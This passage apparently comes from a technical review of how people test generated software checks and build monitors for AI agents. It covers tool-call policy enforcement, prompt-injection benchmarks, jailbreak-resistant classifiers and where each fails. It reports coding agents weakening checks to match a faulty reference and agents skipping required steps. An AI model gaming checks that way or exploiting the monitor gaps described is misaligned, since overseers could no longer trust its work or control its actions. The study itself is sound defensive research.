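2. For each requirement, it altered the correct implementation to violate only that one, and wrote scenarios that expose the difference. The researchers discarded any altered version that the original tests caught.
3. A second model, GPT-5.6-sol, voted three times on whether the altered version violated the intended requirement and no other.
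4. Each surviving version also served as a valid alternative for neighbouring requirements, because it still satisfied those.

Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks by hand and agreed with the models' labels on 98% of them.

The agent receives one requirement, the repository and a reference implementation, which may or may not comply. It has to write scenarios that exercise the code and checks that work on any scenario, including ones it did not write. The researchers then run the harness on the correct implementation, the violating one and the valid alternatives, and calculate three rates:

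- The detection rate is the percentage of tasks where the checks reject the violating implementation.
- The false-alarm rate is the percentage where they reject the correct implementation or a valid alternative.
- The faithfulness rate is the percentage where they reject the violating implementation and accept all the others.

In the main experiment, the reference was always correct:

| Agent | Detection | False alarms | Faithfulness |
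|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

Codex here is a coding agent, not the 2022 model of the same name. The 95% confidence intervals for faithfulness extend 6 to 8 points either way, so the one-point gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6-sol is too small to show that either is more faithful.

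A model can have a high detection rate and still raise false alarms. GPT-5.6-sol's detection rate is 19.9 points higher than its faithfulness rate, so on about a fifth of the tasks its harness caught the violation but also rejected a program it should have accepted.

Not all of these false alarms would bother an engineer. Each "valid alternative" violates a neighbouring requirement of the same feature, so checks that reject it for that reason have found a real bug but attributed it to the wrong requirement. Rejecting the correct implementation is clearly a mistake, and the agents did this on 0% to 15% of a subset of 100 tasks.

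### A check that requires too much

One task concerns `validate`, a function in the astronomy library astropy. It must raise a TypeError, Python's error for a value of the wrong type, if it receives anything other than None, a string or a Cosmology object. The correct implementation's error message mentions strings and Cosmology objects, but the requirement doesn't specify any message.

Suppose an agent writes a check that calls `validate(1)` and requires both a TypeError and a message containing the word "Cosmology". Here is how it compares with a faithful check, using an invented alternative implementation with a shorter message:

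| Implementation | Result of `validate(1)` | Faithful check | Check that also tests the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | TypeError, "must be a string or Cosmology" | accepts | accepts |
| Violating | returns 1 | rejects | rejects |
| Alternative | TypeError, "invalid value" | accepts | rejects |

The two checks give the same results in the first two rows. Many earlier benchmarks used only one correct implementation, so both checks would have scored full marks on them.

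GPT-5.6-sol's actual harness for this task was faithful to the specification. It tried values that must cause a TypeError, along with None, strings and a Cosmology object, but required the error only for values that the specification excludes.

### Weak scenarios or weak checks?

A harness can miss a violation because its scenarios never trigger it or because its checks don't detect it. For example, one function in the benchmark accepts settings for a judge model and uses defaults if the caller supplies none. The violating version always uses the defaults, so scenarios that never supply settings can't expose it. Another function calculates the edges of a histogram's bars, and its violating version moves the inner edges by 0.1. The scenarios may trigger this violation, but a check that only counts the bars will miss it.

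To separate these causes, Zhong and colleagues kept each agent's checks but replaced its scenarios with ones known to expose the violation, wherever the checks and new scenarios were compatible. The checks then caught about two-thirds of the violations GPT-5.6-sol had missed, half of those GLM-5.3 had missed, and about a quarter of those missed by Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

False alarms come from the checks, since a faithful check should accept a compliant program on any scenario. They made up 42% to 60% of failures, depending on the agent. Even if weak scenarios caused every miss that the researchers could not retest, weak scenarios would explain at most 33% to 42% of an agent's failures. Most failures therefore came from the checks, and generating more scenarios would not fix them.

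### When the reference is wrong

In a second experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave the agents the violating implementation as the reference, using the subset of 100 tasks. The instructions still told the agents to follow the specification where the two differed. This table shows each rate with a correct reference, then with a violating one:

| Model | Detection | Rejects the correct implementation | Faithfulness |
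|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% | 52% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% | 52% → 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% | 68% → 39% |

Faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 points. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents base their checks on the implementation they see rather than on the specification.

The evidence for copying is clearest for Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. When their checks rejected the reference, they usually treated the checks as wrong and changed them, so the final harness often accepted the violation. Some of Claude Opus 5's harnesses accepted the violating implementation and rejected the correct one.

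GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually treated the reference as wrong. Their checks detected almost as many violations as before but rejected the correct implementation far more often. One plausible reason is that when a check rejects a correct reference, the agent can see that the check is too strict. If the reference is faulty, the agent can attribute every rejection to errors in the code and leave the excessive requirement in place.

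Allowing the agents more model calls did not solve the problem. Zhong and colleagues also tested limits of 30 and 50 calls instead of 80. The two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, often failed to finish within 30 calls, and the harnesses they did finish became more faithful only when the limit rose from 50 to 80. The extra calls made little difference to the other two models.

### Limits of the benchmark

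Zhong and colleagues describe their faithfulness rates as upper bounds because each harness is tested against only a few implementations. A check that requires too much can still pass if none of those implementations breaks the extra requirement. The rates are upper bounds only if the labels are correct, though, and the manual review suggests that a small number may be wrong.

They also note that the tasks are unevenly spread across repositories and cover only Python, and that the models may have seen the original code in training. The violating and alternative versions are new, which reduces this last problem. The violations are also harder to find than ordinary bugs, because the researchers kept only those that the original tests missed. The detection rates therefore don't measure how many ordinary bugs a generated harness would catch.

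### From Python functions to learned systems

The benchmark tests checks on ordinary Python code, so applying its results to learned systems requires extrapolation. Violations in this code also appear the same way on every run, unlike those of a language model. Only two of the 291 tasks concern the order of events, as the refund rule does, while nearly half concern a function's return value. The exact percentages therefore poorly predict the shop's results. Translating an agent's written policy into enforceable rules also raises further difficulties.

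The tendency to copy a reference probably carries over. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to write a harness for the refund rule and gives it recordings of the current customer-service agent. If that agent always looks up the order before requesting approval, the harness may require this sequence and raise false alarms when a new model requests approval first. If the current agent sometimes uses the approval for one order to refund another, the harness may accept that too.

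The shop also can't find excessive requirements by running its checks on a trusted implementation, as some software teams can, because a learned system usually has no version that anyone has certified as correct. The experiment with violating references most closely matches this situation, although the shop's agent may comply most of the time.

For rules about events, engineers can partly replace the missing reference with traces they write by hand. For example, "approve order 17, refund order 17" should pass, and "approve order 17, refund order 18" should fail. The set should include several compliant traces, some with an order lookup and some without, because a single compliant trace would not expose a check that requires too much. For a rule like "handle complaints fairly", people would have to label whole conversations instead.

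## Replay studies of rules generated for language-model agents

A language-model agent writes messages and makes tool calls, and the tool calls are much easier to check. Each call consists of a tool name and arguments of fixed types, such as an order number and an amount of money. Software outside the model carries out the calls, so it can log each one before running it or refuse to run it. Messages have no such structure, so an agent can promise a refund in many different ways, and software can't retract the promise once a customer has read it.

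Researchers who generate rules for agents therefore concentrate on tool calls. Several have tested their rules by replaying recorded runs.

### Enforcement outside the model

Policy-as-code expresses rules about permitted actions as code that a separate program enforces. The program checks each tool call before it runs and allows or denies it. A persistent user might get the model to ignore its instructions, but this won't affect the program's decisions unless a rule depends on facts that the program takes from the conversation.

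AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun introduced in 2025, is an early rule language for language-model agents. Engineers write the rules by hand, and the software evaluates a rule when the agent proposes the action that triggers it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* gives typical rules, such as denying a payment above some amount or requiring a user prompt before any deletion. Such rules are easy to read, but people have to rewrite them for each application, so researchers want to generate them.

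### Generating a hospital policy in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services, which also documents a way to write policies in plain language. In the study described here, one Cedar rule permits every action by default, and "forbid" rules override it. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, generate the "forbid" rules in four steps:

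1. A program derives a schema from the definitions of the agent's tools. The schema lists the tools and the types of their arguments, so that a rule cannot refer to a tool that doesn't exist.
2. Gemini 3 Pro receives the schema, the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the written policy, and drafts the rules.
3. A deterministic critic, built from Cedar's own software, checks the syntax and the schema and looks for rules that have no effect or conflict with each other. It sends any errors back to the generator, for up to three retries.
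4. A judge critic compares the rules with the original text, using a rubric. It consists of two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one to judge the rules and one to verify the judgement.

The deterministic critic can verify that a rule is well formed, but only the judge checks whether the rule means the same as the policy. Mondl and colleagues do not report how often the judge catches a wrong rule.

Mondl and colleagues tested the method on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent looks up patient records, enters measurements and orders medication. The benchmark has no safety policy of its own, so Hong and colleagues had written one in an earlier study. They used GPT-5.2 to draft it and a hazard analysis to expand it, and they hand-coded checks for 23 of its 88 rules. Mondl and colleagues ran this policy through their generator and also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further constraints from the code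 of Hong's tools, such as a requirement that an entry's timestamp be within an hour of the current time. The final rule set was therefore translated partly from plain language and partly from existing code.

The replay covered three conditions, with up to 300 ordinary runs and 50 adversarial runs in each. The adversarial runs used prompts meant to make the agent break the policy. The agent had raw web requests in the first condition, specific tools such as "order medication" in the second, and those tools with Hong's hand-coded checks added in the third. The Cedar rules blocked 30.3% of ordinary runs and 72.0% of adversarial runs in the first condition, 57.7% and 82.0% in the second, and 55.7% and 85.7% in the third.

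In both comparisons with raw web requests, Mondl and colleagues' block rates are lower than the violation rates that Hong and colleagues measured, although Mondl and colleagues describe their rates as consistently higher and attribute this to wider coverage of the policy. On ordinary tasks, Hong and colleagues counted 39.0% of runs as unsafe. If this percentage and the corresponding block rate refer to the same 300 runs, the Cedar rules allowed at least 26 runs that the 23 hand-coded rules would have caught.

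The paper also does not report how many of the 88 rules the Cedar policy covers. The published rules cite 17 numbered clauses of the policy, which has 56 items, not 88, according to a comment in the files. These numbers therefore can't be compared directly with Hong's 23, but they don't show wider coverage either.

### Nearly every write was blocked

The block rates look different after separating runs that tried to write to a patient's record from runs that only read. Mondl and colleagues report the runs with a write, and subtracting these from the totals gives the read-only runs:

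| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs with a write | Of these, blocked | Read-only runs | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw web requests | 89 | 89 | 211 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Specific tools | 84 | 79 | 216 | 94 |
| Ordinary | Specific tools with hand-coded checks | 86 | 85 | 214 | 82 |
| Adversarial | Raw web requests | 34 | 34 | 16 | 2 |
| Adversarial | Specific tools | 33 | 33 | 17 | 8 |
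| Adversarial | Specific tools with hand-coded checks | 32 | 32 | 17 | 10 |

The rules blocked all 99 adversarial runs that contained a write, but also 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that did (97.7%). A one-line policy that forbids all writes would have blocked all of these runs and scored slightly higher. The block rate therefore can't distinguish a faithful policy from one that prevents the agent from doing half its job.

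Most of this comes from two rules that deny any write the user hasn't confirmed. Each fired 416 times. The written policy does require confirmation, so the Cedar rules' denials may well be correct. But the recordings rarely contain a confirmation, so a correct rule and a ban on all writes give almost the same results. A better test would include runs where the user confirms a write and the agent carries it out properly, much as SpecGuardBench includes valid alternative programs.

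Mondl and colleagues present the figures for writes as the stronger result because they think the rules cannot block a run without a write. But the subtraction shows that the rules blocked 94 of the 216 ordinary read-only runs with specific tools. One likely cause is a rule against requesting more than 50 records at once, which fired 139 times. The policy only tells the agent to retrieve what it needs. The limit of 50 is a rule of thumb, explained in a comment in the files, and it would stop a doctor who needs 80 readings to see a long-term trend.

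Mondl and colleagues set out to measure coverage rather than usefulness, and they acknowledge that overly strict rules lead developers to turn protection off. Their results show that a generator can produce a large set of valid rules that run on real logs, but not how many of the rules' denials were correct.

### How individual rules depart from the policy

One clause of the policy requires the user to confirm the exact content of a write, and another requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and have the user confirm it. The two published Cedar rules test the same flag, which is why they fired equally often. The flag becomes true when the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user's latest message confirms. Nothing checks that the write matches what the user confirmed, so an agent could get confirmation for a dose of 5 milligrams and then order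 50.

Cedar has no memory of earlier events, so a separate program has to compute such flags from the log. That program checks whether the user asked for urgent treatment by searching for words such as "urgent", "stat" and "hurry". The message "this is not urgent" would presumably count as such a request.

Two rules about urgency can also conflict. The policy forbids the agent to mark a request as urgent unless the user asked for that. A rule from Hong's code requires the priority of every service request to be "stat", the medical term for immediate. Labeling a routine blood test "routine" therefore breaks the code's rule, while labeling it "stat" breaks the policy's. The deterministic critic might not detect this conflict, because a request with no priority, for example, satisfies both rules. The code's rule fired 280 times. According to a comment in the files, an earlier version of the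 policy's rule, since replaced, blocked urgent requests even when the user had asked for them.

Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules. These sections cover matters such as how the agent presents itself and explains clinical reasoning, and checking them would require a classifier that reads the agent's messages.

### Recordings without approvals

Like MedAgentBench, some other benchmarks have recordings that lack confirmations. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replays recordings from AgentDojo, where agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks and some of the material they read contains hostile instructions. It also uses STAC, a set of 483 recorded chains in which each call looks harmless but the last step does damage. The researchers wrote five rules by hand and checked them with MonPoly, the first-order monitor described earlier. Each rule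 requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, asks for confirmation and deletes the entry. The deletion rule doesn't fire because the approval comes before the deletion. Only six of the 483 STAC chains contain an approval, and none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs does. Neither collection has timestamps.

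When the log doesn't record approvals, the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" forbids every payment. The rules fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (70.1%), but also on 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, where the agent's job is to make payments, they fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs. The researchers conclude that matching against a list of risky keywords would have produced the same verdicts. The choice of monitoring software did not cause the problem, since MonPoly, its formally verified version and DejaVu all flagged the same number of STAC chains (347).

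A better method of extracting approvals would not help with AgentDojo, because the user sends only one message per run, at the start, and so cannot approve anything the agent later proposes. The researchers also examined 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to get confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of them, the user gave permission before the change. These recordings would suit the shop's refund rule much better, but they contain no labelled attacks, so the researchers could not use them to measure detection.

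Rules that use history improve when the log contains that history. In the banking tasks, the researchers replaced "no payment without approval" with "no payment to an account that has never appeared in the customer's records". For GPT-4o, false alarms fell from 11 in 25 ordinary runs to 6 in 25, but detection of attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across all the models, the change removed 75 false alarms from 700 recorded ordinary banking runs. The records have to come from a trustworthy source, though, because an attacker may be able to influence other text in the log.

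Matching tools to predicates also caused errors. The software identified approvals by searching tool names for fragments such as "ack" (for "acknowledge"). Because "Slack" also contains "ack", the software counted some unrelated messaging tools as approvals. Fixing this and a similar mistake with read-only tools raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

The researchers propose that agent logs record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the object and recipient of the action, an approval number, and the state before and after. The software around the agent has this information when it makes the call, so recording it should take little extra work. For the shop, the most important step would be to log each approval as an event with its order number. But an approval field will stay empty if supervisors cannot approve refunds through the system.

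### Rules that refer to earlier steps

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates rules that explicitly connect one step to another. The rules come from the documentation of "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. In one recorded run, an agent processed dashcam video for a self-driving system. It estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to detect moving objects. The rules required it to validate the estimate, but it never did. Every call looked normal, and the final file passed its format check.

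VIGIL first converts the agent's tool calls into events with an action, named arguments, a success or failure status and part of the output. Claude Opus 4.6 then translates the documentation into statements, mostly of six standard forms. One form means "A only after B", and a shared variable can require both steps to concern the same item, as in "refund order *x* only after an approval of order *x*". Finally, a logic solver checks each statement against the events and identifies the call responsible for any violation. The software can block that call before it runs.

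Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 violated their documentation. They compared it with AgentSpec, with Progent (a system that restricts which calls an agent may make) and with Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge that reads the whole run:

| System | Violating runs caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80 compliant runs) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
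| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The samples are small, so VIGIL's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 99%, and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 19%. The test also favours VIGIL somewhat. Li and colleagues used a language model to select many of the runs, looking for skills whose documentation states an enforceable rule, so the results don't cover vague documentation. AgentSpec might also have done better with rules written by someone trying to get the most out of it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* notes that AgentSpec can express some rules about history.

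Still, the advantage of connecting steps seems real, because it nearly disappears when earlier steps don't matter. On AgentDojo, where Li and colleagues say most violations are visible in a single call, VIGIL caught 298 of 300 violations and AgentSpec caught 290, with similar numbers of false alarms. VIGIL's performance also depends on the details in the log. When the researchers removed information about each call's arguments, its detection rate on the main test fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

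One of VIGIL's false alarms came from a translation error. The documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the generated rule omitted the word "bulk" and fired when the agent moved a single appointment. The formula was still valid, so the solver applied it without reporting an error. One of the violations VIGIL missed involved a script that created an archive and deleted the original file. The documentation required an integrity check between these steps, but both happened inside the script, so neither appeared in the log as a separate event.

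The translation also depends on the run. Claude may use only the actions, argument names and values that have occurred in that run, which prevents it from inventing tools. But nobody can then review the exact rules before the agent starts, unless the operator reuses an earlier translation. Translating takes about four seconds, and the solver's check takes 0.27 seconds.

Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of which the researchers confirmed as violations. In one case, the Databricks documentation required the agent to stop if a command-line program was out of date, but the agent continued after its version check failed. In another, NVIDIA's documentation set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. The agent had not broken any written rule, so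 the alert exposed a gap in the specification. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

### Translation into Datalog

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog, a logic language from database research. Their system, FORGE, stores an agent's messages, tool calls and results as a graph and evaluates the rules before each action. A simple version of the refund rule would be:

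`Deny(a) :- Refund(a, x), not Approved(x).`

The symbol `:-` means "if", so the rule denies action *a* if *a* refunds order *x* and the facts so far include no approval of *x*.

Datalog rules can also refer to themselves, which lets them follow a chain of influence of any length. For example, one rule marks a message as untrusted if it depends on another untrusted message. Another blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file. Nobody can determine exactly which parts of a language model's input influenced its output, so FORGE assumes that each output depends on everything the model had read. This avoids missing an influence but can block harmless actions.

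Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no denied action will run, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and receives correct facts. They say the guarantee doesn't cover the translation of a written policy into Datalog, during which a language model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support or misstate a condition. They therefore add two checks before deployment, a coverage check that every requirement has at least one rule and a faithfulness check that the text justifies each rule.

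Both checks are sensible, but errors can pass them. The Cedar rule on confirming the content of a write would pass the coverage check because a rule for that clause exists. It would fail the faithfulness check only if the reviewer noticed that the flag ignores the content. Testing the rule on a few short traces, including one where the agent changes the dose after confirmation, would expose the error more reliably. The paper's main experiments measure how agents perform under the finished policies, not how often the translation was wrong.

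### How agents respond to a denial

A block rate from replay is hard to interpret because replay can't show how an agent reacts to a denial. If the Cedar rules deny an unconfirmed write, a live agent might ask the user and try again, which would add one message. It might also give up, or look for another tool that does the same thing. Replay counts the run as blocked in all these cases.

Replay can also hide faults in the rules. One Cedar rule denies every tool call while a flag for a recent tool error is set. In a recording, the agent's next call may succeed and clear the flag. In a live session, the rule would block that call, so a single error would block every later tool call in the session unless something else cleared the flag.

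The timing of alarms is similarly hard to interpret. In the AgentDojo replay, a rule fired on a call before the final harmful one in 52.4% of successful attacks, but blocking that earlier call would not necessarily have prevented the attack. The call may have been a legitimate part of the task, and the agent might still have gone on to make the harmful one.

Palumbo and colleagues ran their agents live, and their results show that a block rate can be misleading. In one experiment, a group of agents assessed the side effects of drugs and needed a supervisor's approval before querying official drug labels. Without enforcement, the agents broke this rule in all 15 trials, so a replay would have reported a block rate of 100%. When FORGE enforced the rule, it denied 40 calls, and the agents then requested approval and tried again. They reached the correct answer in all 15 trials, just as they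 had without enforcement.

Enforcement even improved results on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. Palumbo and colleagues translated the benchmark's airline and retail policies into Datalog and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, although Gemini's airline score fell by 1.5 percentage points. Nearly all the airline gain came from the 33 of 150 task-model combinations in which FORGE denied at least one action, where success rose by 31.1 points. The benchmark requires agents to follow the policy, so denying an action that breaks it can give the agent a chance to correct its mistake.

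On AgentDojo, FORGE made agents much less useful. With GPT-4o and a prompt that repeats the user's request, its best policy reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy, which denies most consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted, reduced completion to 33.2%. The policies differ from those for τ²-Bench, so the comparison isn't exact, but being able to consult a user probably matters too. After a denial, a τ²-Bench agent can go back to its simulated customer, whereas an AgentDojo agent has nobody to ask. The effect of the shop's refund rule would likewise depend on how quickly a supervisor answers.

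## Experiments with classifiers built from written rules

Some of the shop's rules, such as the one against promising a refund before a supervisor approves it, concern what its agent writes rather than which tools it calls. Engineers can turn such a rule directly into a statistical monitor. They can generate examples from the rule and train a classifier on them, or have a language model read the rule each time it judges a message.

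### Training on generated examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", which here means a list of permitted and forbidden content, not Anthropic's document on Claude's behaviour. In their main automated test, the list forbids help with chemical weapons and permits topics such as school chemistry and cooking. They build the monitor in five steps:

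1. A language model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests writes requests for every item on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes accidental refusals, since a refusal labelled "harmful" would teach the classifier the wrong thing.
3. Software varies the examples, for instance by translating and paraphrasing them.
4. Engineers add harmless text from other sources and fine-tune two classifiers. One reads the user's request. The other scores the answer after each token (a word or part of a word), so the system can stop an answer partway through.
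5. They choose alarm thresholds that catch as many violations as possible while keeping false alarms on ordinary conversations below a set limit.

The permitted items matter as much as the forbidden ones. Adding examples generated from the permitted items improved detection by over 40%. The shop would also need examples of permitted replies, such as "I'll ask my supervisor about a refund", which mentions a refund but doesn't promise one.

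The researchers measured missed violations by trying to obtain forbidden information from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with methods absent from the training examples. A language model graded the answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% of attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers therefore missed about one in twenty of the attempts that would otherwise have worked.

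On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. False alarms were much more common near the boundary of the rule. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of users' chemistry questions and 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very difficult science test. These higher figures may be a better guide for the shop, because its agent discusses refunds all day. An early prototype that prioritized detection refused about 44% of traffic.

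Sharma and colleagues estimate that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

### A cheaper second generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced this computation with a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the guarded model's activations, which are numbers the model already computes while writing an answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For one 27-billion-parameter model, this would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

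The probe scores every exchange. If the score is high enough, a larger classifier scores the request and answer together, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block. In a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

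Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. A serious failure here means a tester found a single method that extracted detailed answers to more than five of the forbidden test questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious failures | Test queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
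| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear, but the improvement in detection is less certain. The final design failed only once, so its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand queries, above the 0.019 measured for the first design. The test questions and the testers' rewards also changed between rounds.

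Anthropic reports that refusals of harmless queries fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Much of this fall probably did not come from the new design, since the table shows a rate of only 0.073% for the older design. The 0.05% also counts everything the system flagged, including any real violations, so it is an upper limit on false alarms.

### Reading the policy at the moment of judgment

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, both free to download, that classify text according to a written policy. A developer supplies the policy and the text, and the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Ordinary classifiers are trained on labeled examples without being given the policy behind the labels. With these models, the developer can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining. OpenAI first developed this approach in an internal tool called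 Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model received several policies at once and had to label a text correctly under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b succeeded on 46.3% of texts, Safety Reasoner on 52.2%, and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking on 43.2%.

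On a public moderation dataset from 2022, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so it doesn't show the rate of either error, and anyone choosing a model would need to know both. A model that misses 5% of violations and is wrong in about 26% of its alarms gets this score, and so does one that misses about 26% of violations and is wrong in 5% of its alarms.

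OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than one that reads a written policy. Reading a policy also takes a lot of compute. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute, and in some domains the company uses small classifiers to select the texts worth checking. Some models need several calls per text. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), one model had to read each social media post ten times, once for each category of harm.

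### Do the models follow the policy they are given?

A model may recognise harmful content from its training and make little use of the policy it is given. *LPG* (2026) tests for this by deleting from the policy only the rule that a text violates, so that the correct verdict becomes "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which is specialised for applying supplied policies, did so in only 36%. All three setups were already weak classifiers, with F1 scores of at most 56.6%, so larger models may do better.

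Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested larger models on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies. The simplest policies contain about 16 independent rules. The next add exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total. The hardest have about 33 rules written in terms of invented concepts, so a model can't rely on familiar ideas of what is harmful. A model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation violates. This table shows how often each succeeded:

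| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exact matching is a harsh measure. If errors were independent, GPT-5.5 would need about 96% accuracy on each rule to score 54.0% on the simplest policies, and about 94% to score 12.9% on the hardest. These rates would still produce many wrong verdicts on a busy service line. The scores exclude the 7.9% of cases that GPT-5.5 refused to judge.

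Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote of three models set the correct answers. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the sample they reviewed. If just 1% of the labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, a perfect model would still fail about 28% of the hardest cases.

The largest gain came from judging one rule at a time, which raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score from 2.0% to 42.3% on policies with exceptions. For each rule, the software gives the model the relevant parts of the policy, so the model doesn't have to find them. But a policy with 29 rules then takes 29 calls. As a compromise, *RePolicy* (2026) proposes a model that chooses which policies to read from a library of 30.

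The invented policies test whether models can apply unfamiliar rules, but not quite whether they can follow rules that contradict common norms. For example, a business might allow insults in a comedy chatbot but forbid any mention of the weather. Deleting a rule comes closer to testing whether models can follow such policies, because the model must accept something it may have learned to reject. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) train models for this directly, using pairs of examples in which a change to the policy or the agent's behaviour changes the correct verdict.

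### When the rule changes, is unclear or is rarely broken

Suppose the shop decides that its agent may promise refunds below 20 pounds without approval. With a classifier trained on generated examples, engineers have to edit the list, generate new examples, retrain the classifier and reset its thresholds. If the shop uses a model that reads the policy, they only have to write a new sentence. The shop should still test the model again, because the *LPG* results suggest that a model may keep enforcing the old rule.

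Reusing an old classifier for a new rule is even riskier. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier for harmful content. The classifier missed 15% of violations in a curated set, with 9% false alarms. It missed 46% of AgentDojo's hostile instructions to agents, with 10% false alarms.

Retraining may not remove a model's existing concept of harm either. Sharma and colleagues built classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the version with no earlier safety training or other fine-tuning worked best. They suggest that safety training gives a model a broader concept of harm than the one in the written rule. But a version trained only to be helpful also did worse than the one without fine-tuning, so safety training may not fully explain the result.

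An ambiguous rule causes different problems for the two methods. A rule about promises, for example, may not settle whether "I'm sure we can sort this out" is a promise. If the generator labels such sentences as promises, the classifier will probably do so consistently, but the shop may never notice that the interpretation came from a model. A model that reads the policy may label them differently from one message to the next, although the shop can use its written reasoning to see which words to clarify. A model can make mistakes even when the rule is clear. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook a statement that a chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else for the chatbot's own view. A model making the same mistake here would flag "I can't promise you a refund" as a violation.

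Generated examples have an advantage for violations that have rarely or never happened, because a language model can write thousands of examples, but nobody knows in advance how closely they resemble real violations. A model that reads the policy needs no examples, but running it on every message to catch a few violations takes a lot of compute. If a smaller classifier selects the messages first, any violation it misses never reaches the larger model. With either method, false alarms will outnumber correct ones if violations are rare enough.

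### Verdicts without a proof

A compiled monitor for the refund rule gives the verdict its formula requires on every trace, provided its predicates are correct. Neither type of classifier has this guarantee. A 5% miss rate in a test can't establish whether the classifier will judge the next message correctly, and the rate may differ for messages unlike those in the test.

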